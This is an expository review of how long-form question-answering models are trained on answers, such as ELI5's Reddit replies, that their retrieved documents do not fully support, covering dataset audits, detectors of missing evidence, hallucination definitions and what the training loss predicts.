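# Training question-answering models on long answers that their source documents do not support

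## How long-form question answering is trained, and what is claimed about it

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more of text, usually with the help of retrieved documents. The questions often begin with "why" or "how" and need more than a name or a date as an answer. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model for the task, which means they take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each example contains a question, some documents and an answer that the model should learn to produce.

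In some long-form question-answering datasets, people wrote the answers first and a search program gathered the documents afterwards, so the documents may lack part or all of an answer. A common claim is that training on such examples teaches models to hallucinate, meaning to present as fact things that the supplied documents do not establish. The claim is plausible, but it does not distinguish between several things a model might learn, which need different evidence.

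### From a forum thread to a training example

Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, built the dataset at the centre of the argument from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They collected about 272,000 questions and kept the top-voted reply to each as the reference answer, the text that a model is trained to reproduce. For evidence, they searched a July 2018 crawl of the web and took the 100 most relevant pages for each question. From these pages they picked out the sentences whose distinctive words best matched the question's, added a sentence of context on either side, and joined 15 such passages into one supporting document. Supporting documents average 858 words and answers 131.

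One example in the dataset asks how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. Its supporting document, 1,070 words of web text, explains that jellyfish have no brains but do have primitive nerve cells, which help them orient themselves in the water and sense light and touch. The web pages are not entirely consistent, and the excerpts on Facebook Research's project page for the dataset include both a remark that most jellyfish "barely have nervous systems" and an objection that they do have central nervous systems.

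The reference answer is 327 words long. It starts with the same points, that jellyfish have no brain and a "rough nervous system", then adds that most jellyfish have short lives, sometimes only a couple of hours, and are over 95% water. The excerpts that Fan and colleagues print contain nothing about lifespan or water. The Reddit user who wrote the answer had never seen the supporting document and presumably wrote from memory.

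### What fine-tuning does with the example

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, trained a model on ELI5 in a way that shows the procedure plainly. They put seven retrieved documents, the question and the reference answer into one long sequence and trained the model to predict the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Only the answer counted towards the score. With d for the documents, q for the question and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the reference answer, the quantity that training reduces is

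loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | d, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

At each position, the model receives the documents, the question and the reference answer up to that point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is large where the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Suppose the text so far ends with "They're over" and the next token is "95%", treated as a single token for simplicity. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave "95%" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training then adjusts the weights to make "95%" more likely at that position.

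The sum does not depend on whether the supporting document contains "95%", or on whether the model found the figure there, recalled it or guessed. The model is also penalized for giving probability to "mostly", although "mostly water" would be true too. Krishna and colleagues kept the search component fixed while they trained the answer-writing model, so the model could not lower its loss by fetching better pages.

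Developers can also train on long answers without having the model imitate a reference word by word. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning recipe that includes open questions for which the model in training never sees the source documents. A second model is given the documents and checks whether the answer is faithful to them, and this check counts toward the score. The claim about mismatched examples, whose reference answers go beyond their supporting documents, is mainly about training by imitation.

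### Supported, sufficient, true

A document can support an answer fully, partly or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-level scale for the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems. A sentence has full support if the passage it cites backs all of its information, partial support if the passage backs only some, and no support if the passage backs none. In one example, an answer about the singer Taylor Swift says that a relationship inspired her song "Dear John". That sentence gets full support from a passage about her writing the song after the break-up. Another sentence mentions an eleven-year age gap and says she felt taken advantage of. It gets partial support because its passage covers the age gap but not the feeling. The boundaries between grades are not sharp, and human judges working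 from scratch chose the same grade as the model GPT-4o only 56% of the time.

On this scale, the printed excerpts would only partially support the opening sentence of the jellyfish answer, because they do not mention the "innate behaviours" it attributes to jellyfish. They would not support the sentence about water at all.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the documents with the question, not with the reference answer. A question has sufficient context if a plausible answer to it exists given the information in the documents. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. An example can have sufficient documents and still be mismatched. The jellyfish pages may well suffice for a decent answer about nerve cells,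 but the reference answer goes beyond them when it discusses water.

Neither test shows whether a statement is true. The table sorts four statements about jellyfish by whether they are true and whether they are supported. The false and unsupported statement comes from an early language model that Fan and colleagues trained on the dataset, and the false but supported one is a made-up example.

| | True | False |
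|---|---|---|
| **The documents establish it** | "Jellyfish do not have brains" | "Jellyfish are half water", copied from a web page with the wrong figure |
| **The documents do not establish it** | "They're over 95% water" | "The nervous system does not have any nerves" |

Researchers have used "hallucination" for different parts of this table. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call output that contradicts the source intrinsic hallucination and output that the source can neither confirm nor refute extrinsic hallucination, and note that the extrinsic kind may be correct. As models improved, the word spread to cover plain factual error, a shift that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two usages as separate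 rules. The faithfulness rule counts an answer as hallucinated if at least one of its claims does not follow from the reference text. The factual correctness rule does so only if a claim contradicts that text or is a specific falsehood. A correct answer that adds a true detail not supported by the text is therefore hallucinated under the first rule but not the second.

*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) traced model output to the retrieved documents and to the pre-training text. Even for the largest models in the study, about a quarter of the outputs that contained the correct answer were not grounded. This is a problem for a reader who wants to check an answer against its documents, but it may not be for someone who only wants the right answer.

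### Two measuring tools

Many studies score long answers automatically because reading them is slow. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Giving it the supporting document as the first text and an answer as the second provides a rough test of whether the document supports the answer, but a poor test of whether the answer is true. Valjakka and colleagues used an entailment model to compare 900 short model answers with brief reference answers, then checked its results against human labels of factual correctness. At its usual threshold, the entailment model made 474 mistakes, and in 468 of them it marked a factually correct answer as a hallucination.

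ROUGE-L measures word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of each text to get precision and recall, which it then combines. If the reference is "jellyfish do not have brains" and the answer is "jellyfish do have brains", the shared series has four words, precision is 4/4 and recall is 4/5. The combined score is 0.89 out of 1, even though the answer contradicts the reference. On the same 900 answers, even at its best thresholds, ROUGE-L missed 197 hallucinations and raised 48 false alarms, so it erred mostly towards leniency. Results based on either tool need to be interpreted in light of the kind of error it usually makes.

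### What the model knows, and whether it declines

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights without reading a document. If "jellyfish are 95% water" appeared often enough in pre-training, the model can supply the figure when the document lacks it. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient, so a gap in the documents does not always lead to an error.

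Joren and colleagues hold that a model should abstain or ask for more information when the documents and its own knowledge together are not enough to answer the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer and treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts caveats and replies that answer only part of a question. The breadth of the definition matters for long answers because a model can decline one point and explain the rest.

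### The claim and its source

*NewsQs* (Hwang, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) states the claim most bluntly: "Providing source documents that do not fully contain the answer teaches models to hallucinate". Hwang, Dixit and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues for this and did not test it themselves. They make the claim while arguing for a new dataset, 21,000 examples built by generating questions for existing summaries of news articles. They object that earlier datasets used heuristics to gather documents, and they cite Fan and colleagues for the figure that ELI5's supporting documents contain the full answer only 65% of the time.

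Krishna and colleagues report that their model's answers were about as good when they gave it random documents. One possible reason is that the reference answers share few words with the retrieved documents, which they "suspect encourages our model to ignore retrievals". Another is that many test questions closely resemble training questions, so the model could do without documents. The citation presents their suspicion about ignoring documents as an established fact about hallucination.

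Ji and colleagues use the term source-reference divergence for reference texts that contain information missing from their sources, and they consider it the main way that data causes hallucination across many kinds of text generation. But they write only that a model "can be encouraged" by this divergence to produce ungrounded text, and they cite work by Parikh and colleagues in which models still hallucinated when the data had very little divergence.

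### Three effects to test

"Teaches models to hallucinate" could describe at least three changes in a model.

A model may learn to ignore its supporting documents if they seldom help it predict the reference answers during training. Researchers can check for this by replacing the documents with random pages at test time. If the model relies on its documents, its answers should change. This test doesn't show why a model ignores its documents. To find out whether poorly matched training documents are the cause, researchers have to train comparable models on better and worse matched documents and compare the results.

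A model that imitates answers written without the source documents gets no practice in pointing out what those documents lack. The Reddit user who explained jellyfish, for example, never saw the pages and so could not have written "these pages do not cover lifespan". The relevant experiments add some refusals to the training data, for questions whose documents are insufficient, and count how often the model then declines, both when it should and when it should not. Observing finished models provides weaker evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often answered when the context lacked a key detail, and almost never declined on one set of medical questions, but those models had been through several kinds of training, any of which might be responsible.

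**Asserting facts the model has not learned.** When neither the document nor the model's weights contain a fact, the loss still rewards the model for producing it, so the model may learn to state specifics confidently without any basis for them. This effect depends on the model as well as the dataset. The sentence about water, for example, trains a model to guess only if it has not already learned the figure. Experiments therefore sort the training facts by whether the model had already learned them. Wen and colleagues list three studies from 2024 in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar material raised the risk of hallucination.

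A model can show one of these effects without the others. It might ignore every document and answer correctly from memory, or read closely and still never admit a gap. Audits of datasets provide only indirect evidence about all three, since they count mismatched examples and don't test a model. The mathematics of the loss gives predictions for each, assuming training comes close to the minimum. The longest-running research on reference texts that say more than their sources support is on summaries and on descriptions written from tables. These studies mostly count unsupported content, which could come from a model that ignores its source or from one that guesses, and they provide much less evidence about declining to answer.

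## How often the documents lack the answer, and how this is measured

The figure usually cited for mismatched training data comes from Fan and colleagues, who checked 500 examples from their own dataset, ELI5, by hand and found that 65% of the supporting documents contained the full answer. Knowing how the documents were built helps explain what this figure measures, because an answer can be lost at several steps.

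### From a question to 858 words of web text

Fan and colleagues kept a Reddit question if it had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold. They used the top-voted answer as the reference, but for 63% of the questions at least one other answer also met the threshold. The choice of reference therefore depends partly on popularity, and a web page can answer a question well without making all the same points as the reference.

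"ELI5: Long Form Question Answering" first tried Wikipedia as the source of evidence, but it covered too few of the topics. The paper then used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and excluded Reddit, where the answers had been posted. This kept the answers out of their own evidence, but it also removed the only pages certain to contain them.

The 100 pages for each question total about 212,000 words on average, far more than most models of 2019 could take as input. The average supporting document has 858 words, about 0.4% of that total. The rule that selects these words uses TF-IDF similarity, which counts the words a sentence shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

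The rule picks sentences for a question without using the reference answer. Fan and colleagues used the answers only to choose the number of passages per document, 15, by measuring how often documents of different sizes contained a sentence that closely resembled the answer. But a sentence that answers a "why" question often shares few words with it. One training example asks why Oreos soften when they go stale while most other foods, such as bread, harden. The reference answer is that Oreos are drier than the air and take up water, while bread is wetter and dries out. A web page could explain this well without mentioning Oreos or staleness, and the rule would give it a score close to zero.

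### The audit of 500 examples

For the audit, Fan and colleagues drew 500 random examples from the training set and read each one's question, reference answer and supporting document. They judged that 65% of the documents provided the complete answer, including every part of a multi-part question, and that 92% provided something relevant. That leaves 27% with relevant but incomplete information and 8% with nothing relevant. In a training set of 237,000 examples, those shares would come to about 64,000 and 19,000. With a sample of 500, chance could move the 65% by about four points either way.

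Fan and colleagues also report from the audit that 94.5% of reference answers "fully address the question", and add "based on the information in the support document". The figure most likely describes how well the Reddit replies answer the questions, whatever the documents contain. Only 65% of the documents contain a full answer, which is hard to reconcile with almost every reference answer being based on its document. In their appendix, Fan and colleagues also print some reference answers that fail to answer the question and estimate that these make up 5% of the dataset, close to the remaining 5.5%.

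The 65% counts documents that completely answer the question, which is not quite the same as the share of well-matched examples. A document can completely answer the question and still lack part of the reference answer, as the one about jellyfish does. When a document doesn't completely answer the question but the reply does, the reply must include something the document lacks. About 35% of the documents lack a complete answer and about 5% of the replies miss the question, so at least about 30% of ELI5's examples must be mismatched. The true share could be a good deal higher.

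### How much of the answer's wording is on the pages

Fan and colleagues also estimated the best score a system could reach by copying sentences. They gave a program the reference answer and had it select up to ten sentences from the supporting document that reproduced the answer as closely as possible. The selected sentences scored 27.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a metric related to ROUGE-L that counts shared single words in any order. The score rose to 54.8 when the program could choose from all 100 web pages.

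Fan and colleagues conclude that the first cut "severely limits access to relevant information", and a further test supports this. For 1,000 questions, they kept 500 passages instead of the usual handful and checked which passages the program's sentences came from. Less than 9% came from the 20 passages most similar to the question. Those 20 were 4% of the passages, so ranking by similarity to the question was only about twice as good as chance at finding the answer's wording.

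The jump from 27.4 to 54.8 still overstates what better selection would recover. The full pages contain about 250 times as many words as the document, so a program that picks sentences for word overlap will find many that share words with the answer but say something else. The selection from all 100 pages scored 40.3 on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. When Krishna and colleagues compared different human answers to the same ELI5 question, even the most similar pair averaged only 26.2. Sentences picked for overlap can therefore score higher against a reference answer than another person's answer does, so the ceiling measures wording and only loosely reflects information.

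### The Wikipedia version

The system that Krishna and colleagues trained did not use these web documents. In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) rebuilt eleven datasets around a single copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, so that researchers could compare systems that search the same 5.9 million articles. For ELI5, one of the eleven, they kept the questions and answers but replaced the web pages with this copy of Wikipedia.

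Petroni and colleagues looked for evidence in Wikipedia by having four search systems propose passages for each validation and test question. Three crowd workers judged whether each passage held enough evidence to answer the question, and a passage counted if two of them said yes. At least one passage counted for 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions (50%) and 600 of 2,000 test questions (30%). In a similar exercise on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with short answers, the researchers discarded only 8% of the questions, although the workers there also saw a passage already known to contain the answer.

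These ELI5 figures are rough. Agreement between the workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.1, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The share of questions with evidence also depends on which passages the four search systems proposed, and Wikipedia may contain a suitable passage that none of them found.

Petroni and colleagues write that there are "no unanswerable instances in KILT", but for ELI5 they collected evidence only for validation and test questions. For the 272,634 training questions, the statement is an assumption, and their own results make it doubtful, as does Fan and colleagues' early trial with Wikipedia. Developers who train on KILT's version of ELI5 have to use a search program to attach documents, and the programs were weak. On test questions for which workers had found evidence, Krishna and colleagues' system ranked the annotated page among its top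 five results only about a quarter of the time. Other pages can also contain an answer, but many training answers must have been paired with pages that do not contain them.

Krishna and colleagues' count of shared words also suggests that the documents often lack the answer. They took the top-voted answers to ELI5 validation questions and looked for their nouns, names and numbers in the retrieved paragraphs. About 8% of these words were already in the question, another 29% were in the retrieved paragraphs, and more than 60% were in neither. With randomly chosen paragraphs, the 29% fell to 15%. The test counts paraphrases as misses, so it exaggerates the gap, but it is the basis for their suspicion that ELI5 encourages models to ignore documents.

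### Better searches for the same questions

Documents found with a modern search engine can also lack the answer. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) collected documents from several sources for 271 ELI5 questions. They read the documents for 20 of these questions and judged whether they were sufficient to answer them. Documents gathered by WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained to search the web and write answers, were sufficient for 85% of the questions. Pages that people had chosen while writing their own answers were sufficient for 50%, and the results of a plain Bing search for 45%.

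With only 20 questions, the Bing figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. Each set also had only three or four snippets of about 100 words, which left less room for an answer than ELI5's own documents. Still, it is surprising that on this reading half of the sets from human-picked pages fell short, because people had chosen those pages to answer the question.

### Three ways to detect a missing answer

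Cleaning a dataset of 237,000 documents requires an automatic detector, because there are too many to read by hand. Joren and colleagues compared several detectors on 115 cases, each with a question and retrieved text. They labelled the cases themselves, without looking at reference answers, and made them difficult by including text that mentions the right names but doesn't answer the question.

The simplest way to check whether a document contains the answer is to search it for the exact text of the reference answer. This misses answers worded differently and wrongly counts documents where the same words appear for an unrelated reason.

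An entailment model tests whether the text implies that the reference answer is correct. If it does, the text is also sufficient, since it supports at least one answer. But a text can be sufficient without entailing the reference answer. For example, if two people share a name, and the reference answer gives one person's birthplace while the text gives the other's, the text still supports a plausible answer.

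The third detector is a language model that rates whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, without seeing a reference answer. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, their definition and one worked example. Under the definition, text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialist knowledge that the text doesn't supply. The rater may combine facts but not invent the link between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Text that gives a wrong answer can still count as sufficient, because the rater judges only whether the text yields a definite answer.

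Joren and colleagues report rates, from which the counts below follow. Of the 115 cases, 62 had sufficient text and 53 did not.

| Detector | Needs the reference answer | Sufficient cases it accepted (of 62) | Insufficient cases it let through (of 53) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the answer string | Yes | 47 | 7 | 81% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 45 | 3 | 83% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 58 | 10 | 88% |
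| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 54 | 7 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example | No | 58 | 4 | 93% |

The entailment model accepted the fewest bad cases, but it also rejected 17 good ones, while the best rater rejected four. All these counts are small, and four errors in 53 are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 18%.

Joren and colleagues then ran the best rater on three question-answering datasets. One was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining up to four facts and each come with a fixed set of 20 text snippets. They sampled 500 questions labelled answerable, and the rater still rated the text insufficient for 55.4% of them. If the error rates from the 115 cases carry over, correcting for them raises this only to about 57%. HotPotQA, a similar dataset for which they retrieved five passages per question, also had a low share of sufficient text. FreshQA, which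 comes with hand-picked supporting web pages, had a much higher share. Raising the text limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens gave practically the same results.

These three datasets have short answers, so they show that missing evidence is common in question answering generally, but not how common it is in long-form data. Hwang and colleagues also criticise the long-answer datasets ASQA, AQuaMuSe and DuReader, but the only share they cite is the 65% for ELI5. That figure may not hold for datasets with different questions and search methods. NarrativeQA sometimes comes up in the same discussions, but its answers are short, averaging fewer than five words.

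The rater's yes-or-no verdict is also too coarse for the 27% of ELI5 documents that contain part of an answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reused Joren and colleagues' instructions with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and compared records in pairs. Both records received the same verdict in 26 to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, so the rater could not rank them.

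### What a filter leaves behind

A developer with a detector can drop the examples it flags. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 examples are mismatched because their documents lack a full answer, as in Fan and colleagues' audit, and the other 650 are good. A detector with the best rater's error rates keeps 93.5% of the good examples, or 608, and about 8% of the mismatched ones, or 28. It discards 42 good examples, and 4.4% of the 636 that remain are mismatched.

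The entailment model would leave a similar share of mismatched examples, about 4%, but it would discard 178 good ones. The share left also depends on how many examples were mismatched to begin with. Workers found no evidence for 70% of KILT's test questions. If the same share of examples lacked an answer here, the best rater would leave nearly 17% mismatched. If only 35% lacked an answer but the rater's true error rate on mismatched examples were 18%, at the top of the plausible range, it would leave about 9%.

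In this calculation, an example counts as good if its document has enough information to answer the question, so the jellyfish example would probably pass the filter. Removing examples with that kind of mismatch requires comparing the document with the reference answer.

The filter behind NewsQs compares the reference answer with the question instead. Hwang and colleagues generated questions for the summaries in Multi-News, a collection of news article clusters, each with a human-written summary that serves as the reference answer. A classifier estimated whether each summary answered its question, and they kept the best 21,000 of 54,000 examples.

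The classifier takes only the question and the summary as input, not the articles. The filter removes questions that don't suit their answers, which is useful when a model wrote the questions, but it can't check whether the summary's claims appear in the articles. Whether NewsQs avoids the fault that Hwang and colleagues see in ELI5 therefore depends on how faithful the Multi-News summaries are to their articles.

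It isn't a strict test of questions either. Its scores correlated at 0.41 with human ratings of whether a question was acceptable. One of the two examples that Hwang and colleagues print asks for the most Earth-like planet in the solar system, but the answer is about Kepler-438b, which it places hundreds of light-years away.

### Why long answers are harder

The 115 cases in Joren and colleagues' comparison came from datasets with short answers. A paragraph-length answer will almost never appear word for word in a document, so searching for the exact string can't show whether the document supports it. An entailment model is also hard to apply, because a long answer makes many statements and the document may support only some of them. The natural remedy is to check one sentence at a time.

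People can judge fairly consistently whether documents support a sentence. Chen and colleagues had three annotators label each of about 4,000 sentences from model-written answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a set of documents. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. KILT's workers, who had to decide whether a passage contained enough to answer an open question, had an agreement of 0.1. The statistics and the tasks both differ, but comparing a sentence with a text seems much easier than saying what a full answer would need. Whole answers are also hard to compare with each other. The people who compared ELI5 answers for Krishna and colleagues took about two minutes per pair, often didn't know the subject, and struggled most when an answer was partly right.

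Chen and colleagues then tried to automate the labelling. Their best entailment model compared each answer sentence with every sentence in the documents and kept the highest score. It was right a little over 80% of the time, about 15 points below the human level. The method is inherently weak on answer sentences that combine facts from two places, because no single document sentence entails them. For answers that language models wrote from the documents, the entailment model's estimate of support was one to 11 points lower than the annotators'. For answers they wrote without the documents, its estimate was nine to 12 points higher.

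They also applied the model to answers that people had written using documents. It classified 76% of the sentences as supported by the documents the writers had used, but only 19% as supported by the results of a Bing search for the same question. The true share for the Bing results may be lower, since the entailment model tended to overestimate support from documents the writer had not seen. Yet Chen and colleagues had judged the Bing results sufficient for 45% of the questions they read, though this figure and the 19% come from samples of different sizes. Most of the answers' sentences were thus unsupported even though the search results often contained some good answer. ELI5 got its documents in the same way, by searching with the question after someone had written the answer, so its reference answers may be less supported by their documents than the 65% suggests.

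Errors also add up over a long answer. ELI5's reference answers average 6.6 sentences. If a detector recognises each supported sentence 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer of seven sentences passes only 70% of the time. At 80% per sentence, it passes 21% of the time. A developer can allow one or two sentences to fail the check, but then some examples with real gaps will get through.

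### Error rates of detectors in 2026

Newer detectors are better but still far from reliable. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compares several on the same sentences from three benchmarks. RAGTruth contains model-written answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people have marked the unsupported passages. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions. The table gives the probability that a detector rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

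| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| AlignScore, a trained fact-checker | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Language model as judge | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Change in likelihood without the documents | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The judge was a 14-billion-parameter model, much weaker than the strongest available, so a stronger judge might score higher. It also used far more computing time than any other method.

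Bouke studies the method in the last row. A language model computes a sentence's probability with the documents in its input and again without them. Removing the documents should lower the probability of a sentence that depends on them, but hardly change that of an unsupported one. The method needs no labelled training data. It works worst when a model could have produced the sentence from memory, because then even a supported sentence's probability barely changes.

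Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, found a more serious failure in a related method, which flags answers that a model finds improbable given the documents. When they planted false or unsupported details in short answers, the method scored between 0.81 and 0.91 on the same scale. They then supplied only the top search result, which often left the evidence incomplete, and labelled the unsupported answers that the models produced without any planting. In two combinations of model and dataset, the score fell to 0.29 and 0.20, which is worse than guessing, because the method rated unsupported answers as safer than supported ones. Supplying a second passage raised both scores to about 0.75.

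They explain that a model can give a high probability to a fact it has learned, whether or not the document contains it. The same problem arises when a Reddit reply is full of common knowledge that the attached pages leave out. A detector based on likelihood would probably not flag "They're over 95% water", for example. Such methods are therefore a poor choice for cleaning ELI5.

A detector can also have a good ranking score and still raise many false alarms. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split answers from RAGTruth into single claims and had a language model check each against its source. The model's ranking score was 0.88, as good as any in Bouke's table, and at the threshold they used it caught 86% of the unsupported claims. But of the 2,584 claims it flagged, human annotators had marked only 1,035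 as unsupported. The rest were false alarms, which made up about 27% of the acceptable claims. At that rate, nearly every long answer is affected. In their experiment, 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean had at least one claim edited after this check, though these were not typical clean answers, since another detector had already flagged them by mistake.

That other detector judged whole answers, so its results can be compared directly with those of the filter worked out above. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 answers, of which 943, or 35%, contained unsupported content. It flagged 740 of these and missed 203, and it also flagged 176 clean answers. Dropping everything it flagged would leave 1,784 answers, 11% of them with unsupported content. That is more than twice the 4.4% that Joren and colleagues' rates imply for the worked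 example, which started with almost the same share of unsupported answers. Even the 11% may be optimistic, because the detector was the best of five training runs, one of which failed completely, and it was tested on the same kind of model-written answers it had learned from. It was not trained on anything like Reddit replies, whose writers never saw the documents.

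## What the mathematics of training predicts

Even a good detector leaves some mismatched examples in the training data. The loss function partly determines what a model learns from them, and some of the effects can be derived mathematically.

### Where the loss is lowest

The losses on an answer's tokens add up to −log p(a | q, d), where a is the reference answer, q the question and d the supporting document, because the tokens' probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole answer. Training reduces the average of this total loss over the dataset.

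Suppose that many examples have the same question and document but different reference answers, and that P(a | q, d) is the share of them with answer a. Their average loss has two parts:

Σₐ P(a | q, d) × [−log p(a | q, d)] = H(P) + KL(P ‖ p)

H(P) is the entropy, −Σ P log P. It measures how varied the reference answers are and does not depend on the model. KL(P ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/p), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals P. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as the data do. Real datasets rarely repeat a question and document exactly, so a model has to pool examples it represents similarly. P is then the distribution of answers within each pool.

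If the document carries no information about the answer beyond what the question already gives, P(a | q, d) equals P(a | q), and the best model gives the same answers whatever the document says. ELI5's documents do carry some information. The jellyfish answer and its web pages describe the same animals, so the pages still make "no brain" more probable, and Krishna and colleagues found that retrieved paragraphs share more words with the answers than random ones do. A model at the optimum would therefore make some use of the documents. If a trained model ignores them completely, either it stopped short of the optimum or it had already learned what they would have added.

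The same reasoning applies to declining to answer. If no reference answer says that the documents lack the answer, that reply has probability zero under P, and so also under the best model. A model that puts 10% of its probability on declining must multiply the probability of every other reply by 0.9, which adds about 0.11 to the loss on every example. In practice, training usually ends before the optimum, so a model that learned to decline in earlier training may still do so sometimes, but fine-tuning on such data makes this less likely.

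### A hundred questions with two possible answers

Imagine 100 questions that a model can't answer from memory. Each has two possible answers that are equally likely given the question alone. For 65 of them, the document states the right answer, and for the other 35 it contains nothing useful. The people who wrote the reference answers knew the facts, so all 100 references state the right answer.

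The best model gives the stated answer a probability of 1 in the 65 clear cases and splits its probability evenly between two answers in the other 35. Its loss is zero on the 65 and 0.69 on the 35, for an average of 0.24. If it were overconfident and put 0.9 on one answer and 0.1 on the other, its average loss on the 35 would rise to 1.20.

So the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty accurately, but a reader sees only one answer, worded as firmly as the references. On the 35 questions, the model gives an answer that the document doesn't support, and half of those answers are wrong. As a result, 35% of all its answers are unsupported and 17.5% are false, even though every answer in the training data was true. If the model had learned the 35 answers in pre-training, they would still be unsupported, but none would be false.

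If a developer changes the 35 targets to "not in the documents", the best model gives that reply in those cases instead of guessing, and its loss falls to zero. If the developer relabels only a share r of them, the model declines with probability r and gives each of the two answers a probability of (1 − r)/2. Many systems output the most probable reply instead of drawing one at random, and they would decline only if r were above one third.

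The effect of deleting the 35 examples is less certain. The remaining data contain no documents that lack the answer, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to such documents. Its response to them depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises.

In every version of the example, the best model reads the 65 good documents correctly. Ignoring all the documents would raise its average loss from 0.24 to 0.69. The advantage of reading shrinks as mismatched examples become more common. If only five of the 100 documents contained the answer, reading them would lower the average loss by just 0.03, which is a weak training signal. Still, the optimum alone can't explain why a model would misread or disregard a good document, so this kind of harm must have a further cause.

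### When the model cannot tell the cases apart

One possible cause is that a model may not recognise which documents contain the answer. Suppose each of the 35 useless documents mentions one of the two possible answers, and this answer is right half the time. If these documents look just like the 65 good ones, the model can only learn how often the mentioned answer is right overall, which is in 65 + 17.5 = 82.5 cases out of 100. It minimises its loss by giving the mentioned answer a probability of 0.825 every time. When it draws its answers at random from these probabilities, it contradicts about 11 of the 65 good documents.

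The table gives the expected results for answers drawn in this way, rounded to whole numbers.

| Targets for the 35 useless documents | Model can tell the cases apart | Result on the 65 good documents | Result on the 35 useless documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Yes | 65 correct | 35 guesses, half of them false |
| The right answer | No | 54 correct, 11 false | 35 guesses, half of them false |
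| "Not in the documents" | Yes | 65 correct | 35 refusals |
| "Not in the documents" | No | 42 correct, 23 refusals | 12 refusals, 23 guesses, half of them false |

If the model can't tell the good documents from the useless ones, relabelling removes the 11 false answers on the good documents, but it also cuts correct answers from 54 to 42 and still leaves 23 guesses on the useless documents. A system that always outputs the most probable reply would follow the document all 100 times, whether or not the targets were relabelled, so it would make no mistakes on the good documents.

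Models fall somewhere between the two extremes. Even the best rater in Joren and colleagues' comparison made some mistakes, and earlier or smaller models would probably make more. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gives some evidence of how irrelevant text interferes. Statements that agree with what a model has learned and statements that contradict it form separate clusters in the model's internal activations, but the clusters become less distinct when irrelevant text surrounds the statements. Adding passages that resembled the question but were off topic also cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 59%. This evidence is indirect, because agreeing with a model's memory is not the same as containing the answer.

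### How well-matched examples can weaken reading

Models can also learn to rely less on documents that do contain the answer. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models of about seven billion parameters, Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral, on general collections of instructions and responses. Every 50 training steps, they tested the models on texts that contradicted what the models had learned in pre-training. In one text, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. A model that still names Kabul as the capital is relying on memory instead of the text. Other tests used 500 biographies with swapped details, or asked for a famous saying with a different last word.

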